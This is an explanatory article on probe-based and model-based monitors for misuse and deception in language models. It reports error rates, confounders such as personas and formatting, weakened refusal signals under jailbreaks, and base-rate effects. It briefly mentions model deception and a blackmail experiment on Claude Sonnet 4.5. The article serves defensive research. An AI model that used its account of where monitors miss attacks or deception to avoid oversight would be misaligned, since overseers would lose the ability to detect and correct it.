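Averaging the scores of all tokens misses the attack because 990 ordinary tokens dilute its signal. Taking the highest token score catches the attack but also flags the harmless text. Only averaging over ten neighbouring tokens separates the two. Kramár and colleagues found the same trade-off in extremely long prompts, where the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens in length. A linear probe with plain averaging missed 99 per cent of the attacks. A probe that used the highest values missed none but flagged 44 per cent of the harmless prompts. The design they selected, which averages over windows of ten tokens, missed 3 per cent of the attacks and flagged 1.2 per cent of the harmless prompts.

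Better pooling of a probe's token scores removes false alarms caused by stray words, but not those caused by a text's topic. If a history lesson discusses a famous hack for ten tokens in a row, and the probe scores each of them at 5, the lesson gets the same result as an attack with the same scores.

### Harmless questions about security

The selected probe's error rates show how much the topic matters. For comparison, Kramár and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify each text.

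| Kind of text | Probe (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts, wrongly flagged | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Harmless questions about security, wrongly flagged | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Harmless longer conversations about security, wrongly flagged | 11.5 | 19.7 |
| Short attacks, missed | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Attacks that develop over several messages, missed | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Attacks rewritten as part of a story, missed | 42.5 | 20.7 |

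The probe flagged harmless security questions, such as requests to explain a past breach or check code for weaknesses, nearly ten times as often as ordinary prompts. The 11.5 per cent figure for longer conversations is less certain because that set may be small. All its percentages are consistent with a total of only 61 conversations. If that is the total, 11.5 per cent is seven conversations, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 22 per cent.

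Probes aren't the only monitors that raise these false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text itself, flagged harmless security questions twice as often. The false alarms also partly reflect how Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold. They weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as one on a security question that resembles an attack, and they consider an occasional false alarm on such questions acceptable.

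### Deception probes

Deception is harder to monitor for than misuse. A misuse monitor can look for a property of the request, but a deception monitor has to distinguish a model that is deceiving someone from one that is reading or writing about deception.

Apollo Research published several linear probes for deception in 2025. To train one, its researchers placed the same true scientific statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest. The probe learned to distinguish the two cases using the activations at all but the last five of the statement's tokens. Because only the instruction differs, the probe may just have learned to detect that someone has asked for dishonesty. Apollo trained another probe on short role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive.

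Researchers often measure such probes by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive response a higher deception score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that honest responses tend to score higher. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites Apollo's AUROCs on new examples of strategic deception, which range from 0.96 to 0.999.

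Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, tested these two probes on responses that resemble deception but aren't meant to fool anyone. In some, the model was being sarcastic or playing a game that allows only wrong answers. In others, it spoke as a medieval peasant or an alien newly arrived on Earth, recited a deceptive line like an actor in rehearsal, or translated one that someone else had written. The probes often had high false-positive rates on these texts. The translations are most similar to the quoted threat, because the model has to represent the deception to translate it accurately but isn't deceiving anyone.

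Whether flagging the medieval peasant is a false alarm depends on what the monitor is for. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says in its default assistant role, even when the model is playing a part. They reason that a falsehood can harm the user whatever produced it. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, with 15 personas such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a party member from George Orwell's *1984*.

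They first compared the personas' false answers with the default assistant's true ones. Most probes did well, but the prompt alone gives the right label in this test, since every false answer follows a persona prompt. They then placed both answers after the same persona prompt. In a further test, they asked for simple facts with a formatting rule, such as an answer in square brackets. The correct answer broke the rule, as in "(13)" for 7 + 6, while the wrong one, "[11]", followed it. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

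| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Correct answer breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Apollo's role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' own data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

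The last column shows that Apollo's instruction probe rated the correct answer as less honest than the wrong one in 83 per cent of pairs. A monitor like this could flag a truthful model because of the brackets it used. Training on replies to the same prompt fixed the persona problem, because the probe could no longer use the prompt to tell replies apart, but it did not affect the formatting problem.

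von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe partly on correct answers that disobey an instruction, so its perfect score in the last column is what they designed it for. Its result with personas is better evidence, because its training data contained none. They still expect other confounders to exist. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on their tests for obedience and two other confounders, yet it scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same persona prompt.

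Further training of the model can also break a probe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites work in which the average AUROC across four models fell to 0.376 on unfamiliar subjects after reinforcement learning that never targeted the probe. The standard deviation was 0.261, so the effect varied widely between models. In the paper's own experiments, probes fitted only on examples where the model complied scored near zero at the final layer, while those fitted on both compliant and deceptive examples scored 1.000.

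When a probe scores near zero, the information is still there, since reversing the probe's answers would make it almost perfect. A likely explanation is that a compliant model gives the true answer, so "this is true" and "this is the answer I will give" coincide in the training data, just as chemistry and harm can coincide in a set of prompts. Once the model starts to answer falsely, a probe that has learned the second concept labels false answers as true and true ones as false.

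### Disputed labels

To measure a deception monitor's false alarms, researchers need examples they can confidently label honest or deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have them.

It is difficult to tell strategic deception from reflex. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe, whereas an opossum plays dead by instinct. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be more like the opossum, in that it doesn't represent Alice's beliefs at all. To find out, researchers would have to change what the model has reason to believe about Alice and see whether its answers change.

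Another difficulty is role-play. MASK, a test of honesty, includes a prompt in which the model plays a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its rigid posture and steady voice in stage directions, then assured the president that everything was secure. MASK would label this response dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed the scenario. When they asked it to guess the job of someone who would write such prompts, it often suggested an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications.

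A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to admit that it wasn't. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, asking the model to stop role-playing almost always worked. Gemini's claim to be Qwen may therefore be a sincere mistake, and in that case a deception monitor would be correct not to flag it.

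Disputes over whether role-play counts as deception can make a worse monitor look better. Suppose a test contains 100 transcripts labelled deceptive, of which 60 are role-play and 40 show a real attempt to mislead. A perfect detector of intent would flag only the 40, while a detector that responded only to dramatic fiction would flag the 60. A developer who trusted the labels would choose the second detector, which would flag people writing fiction and miss every real attempt.

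### Checking an answer without the evidence

A detector can also get the right result without using the evidence that should decide it. Some systems retrieve documents and ask a language model to answer from them. An answer that the documents don't support is a hallucination, so a probe for hallucinations should depend on whether the documents support the answer.

In *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, Magata and Shimomura tested whether hallucination probes need the documents. They trained probes to separate correct from hallucinated answers when the model was given one of three inputs: the question, documents and answer; the question and answer; or the answer alone. On questions about long financial documents, the probe trained with all three parts scored 0.97 on AUPRC, a measure of how well a detector finds bad answers without flagging good ones. The probe trained on the answer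 alone achieved 80.6 per cent of that probe's improvement over the baseline.

The baseline is the share of bad answers in the data. If half the answers were bad, a score of 0.97 would be 0.47 above the baseline, and a probe given only the answer would still score about 0.88. That probe has nothing to check the answer against, so it presumably detects differences in how correct and invented answers are written.

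On a set where Gemini 2.5 Flash had written the hallucinated answers, the answer alone did almost as well as everything together. The signal was much weaker on TruthfulQA, a set of short answers written by people. The documents therefore added something to the financial result, but much less than a score of 0.97 suggests. A fairer test would pair the same answer with documents that support it and with documents that don't. The correct label would change between the two cases, but a probe that relied only on the answer would give the same reading.

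Much of a probe's signal can also be obtained from the model's confidence. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained probes to predict where a model's next-token predictions would be poor. On average across 14 models, 60.3 per cent of the signal disappeared after controlling for the confidence of the model's output, which a developer can see without a probe. In question answering, a probe trained on ordinary text and set to flag 20 per cent of cases still caught about one in eight of the confident errors that confidence alone had missed.

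A reader reported a similarly mixed result from an informal test of the J-lens as a detector, in a comment under the review Anthropic had requested of its J-lens research. The test used a version of Qwen2.5-7B that sometimes follows a hint without mentioning it. The J-lens detector scored 0.746 on new examples, while a baseline that only counted and weighted words scored 0.690. This difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance as a criterion for success, so the test didn't establish that the lens was better than the baseline.

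Other parts of the result favour the lens. It didn't seem to find concealment where there was none, scoring 0.591 on control prompts without hints, which the commenter describes as chance. If chance is 0.5, though, the reported interval of 0.532 to 0.659 lies slightly above it. The lens also kept some signal after the commenter removed the model's written reasoning, while detectors that put activations into words gave the same output for everything. The comment covers one small model and hasn't been peer reviewed.

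### Harmful requests that a model accepts

A monitor that looks for signs of refusal will miss a request that the model recognises as harmful but answers anyway. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined such cases in small chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. It compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the end of the formatting markers that follow it.

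At the end of the request, harmful prompts looked like other harmful prompts, and harmless prompts like other harmless ones, whether the model went on to accept or refuse them. After the markers, prompts instead looked like others that the model treated the same way. Llama 3 refused 96 per cent of harmful requests with the markers and 58.9 per cent without them.

To test the two directions causally, Zhao and colleagues took harmless requests, such as "how to kill the lights in my room?", and added a question asking whether the request could cause harm. The models normally answered "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to one such as "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction still produced "No".

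The refusal result is ambiguous, because "No" is both the correct answer and a natural way to begin a refusal. The harmfulness result is clearer, because a push towards refusing wouldn't make a model agree that turning off the lights is harmful. Steering along the harmfulness direction also made the models refuse ordinary harmless requests, so harmfulness can be an engine concept for refusal.

Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left much of the harmfulness signal in place. Training the models to accept harmful requests also had little effect on the harmfulness signal. In these cases, the model still represents the harm, but the representation no longer seems to lead it to refuse. A monitor can therefore still use this signal to detect harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness signal that matched or outperformed Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model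 trained to detect unsafe requests, across several kinds of jailbreak.

### One million conversations

Even a low false-positive rate produces mostly false alarms if harmful conversations are rare. Suppose that 100 conversations in a million are harmful. One monitor responds to dangerous topics, and another responds to harmful intent:

| | Topic monitor | Intent monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations caught | 99 | 80 |
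| Harmless conversations flagged | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| False-positive rate | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| Alarms that are correct | 0.5% | 7.4% |

The last row divides the harmful conversations caught by all alarms, which gives 99 / 20,099 and 80 / 1,080. In general, if p is the share of harmful conversations, s the share of them that the monitor catches, and f its false-positive rate, then:

share of correct alarms = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

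AUROC doesn't show this problem because it doesn't depend on p. At least half of the intent monitor's alarms would be correct only if it flagged no more than 80 harmless conversations in a million, a false-positive rate of 0.008 per cent. The probe for cyberattacks flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary prompts, which would be about 7,000 in a million.

Which monitor is better depends on its use. The topic monitor catches 19 more harmful conversations than the intent monitor, but raises 1,000 extra false alarms for each. If a person needs three minutes to check an alarm, checking takes about 1,000 hours for the topic monitor and 54 for the intent monitor. The extra work may be worthwhile if each missed conversation could help someone build a weapon. But the topic monitor is a poor choice for blocking users automatically, because it would turn away 20,000 people, many of them students, nurses or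 security engineers with ordinary questions.

A second check can reduce the burden of false alarms. Kramár and colleagues relied on the probe when its score was clearly high or low and sent the remaining cases, about 8 per cent, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

The benefit of having Flash review the topic monitor's alarms depends on whether the two make different mistakes. Suppose Flash reviews all the alarms and makes errors at the same rates as on security questions and short attacks. About 2,800 of the 20,000 false alarms and 90 of the 99 correct ones would remain, so 3 per cent of the remaining alarms would be correct. The real figure would probably be lower, because texts that mislead a probe are likely to be harder than average for Flash too.

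### Whether a monitor needs an engine concept

A monitor only has to predict, so on one view it doesn't matter whether the concept it reads affects the model's answer. Smith and colleagues say that a feature for deception might cause the deception or be a "side product" of it, and that even a feature that only separates true from false statements would be useful to a lie detector. Gupta and colleagues similarly argue that failing to steer a model with a feature doesn't show that the feature is useless for detection. The harmfulness signal in jailbroken models supports this view, since it is most valuable when the model doesn't act on it.

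A correlation can disappear without warning, so a developer who relies on one has to keep testing it on recent conversations and retest it whenever the model, its instructions or its users change.

Others would trust a monitor only if it reads a concept that drives the model's behaviour. If a model can't deceive anyone without representing what that person believes, a monitor that reads this representation should still work on new subjects and in new languages. Gupta and colleagues consider causal evidence appropriate for safety arguments that have to hold when conditions change.

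Showing that a concept drives a model's answers takes a lot of work, and further training may give the model another route to the same behaviour that the original experiments wouldn't reveal. An engine concept can also cause false alarms. When a model summarises a story about a con man, the concept of lying drives the summary, because the model would get the plot wrong without it, but the model itself isn't lying. A deception monitor is reliable only if the concept it tracks drives deception in particular, and causal tests have to include stories, translations and quotations to show this.

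Developers can't intervene on every conversation to test whether a concept drove the answer. The blackmail experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 30 responses per prompt in each condition, because a single response is weak evidence of how often a model does something. At that rate, comparing a million conversations with and without a concept would take 60 million extra responses. Someone would also have to decide which changes in those responses mattered. If the model can send emails or run code, each repetition would need a simulated environment so that the model couldn't repeat its actions in the real world.

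A compromise is to use readouts to form hypotheses and run causal tests only on those. The same comparison for all 1,080 of the intent monitor's alarms would take 64,800 responses, but a developer could begin with the few that a person finds most worrying. The tests take time, so this approach works better for investigating a pattern than for stopping an attack in progress. A negative result also doesn't rule out that the concept drove the answer, since the intervention may have missed a second copy of it.

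A monitor that only predicts deception or misuse seems to be enough for choosing which conversations to review, provided that the developer measures its false alarms on harmless texts about the same topics. A developer who claims that a model is honest because the monitor raised no alarm needs to show much more, including that the model couldn't deceive anyone without triggering the monitor.

### Missed alarms

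The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that a model isn't using a concept, because the model can use concepts that the monitor doesn't show. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, broke lines at the right width without any number appearing in the J-lens. In such a case, lowering the threshold would add false alarms without detecting the missing concept, which contributes nothing to the score.

Some models may be harder to monitor than others. In the Pythia language models, Carmichael found that the signal for poor predictions was readable early in training. In models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads per layer, the signal then largely disappeared, even as their predictions improved. These models may have kept the information in a form that a linear probe can't read.

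Deception might not have a common internal sign. Smith and colleagues imagine a model that is just a huge table of stored replies. Some of the replies would mislead people, but nothing internal would distinguish them from the others. They don't think language models work like this, but they expect simpler kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms. A probe trained on one kind might therefore miss the rest.

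Developers can measure false alarms by reading what the monitor flags, but missed alarms are much harder to count. The intent monitor misses 20 harmful conversations among the nearly 999,000 it doesn't flag, so a reviewer sampling these at random would have to read about 50,000 to find one. Developers therefore have to plant harmful or deceptive examples and count how many the monitor catches. For deception, labeling these examples is again a problem, because a model that plays a liar on request may not represent the same things as one trying to mislead its user.
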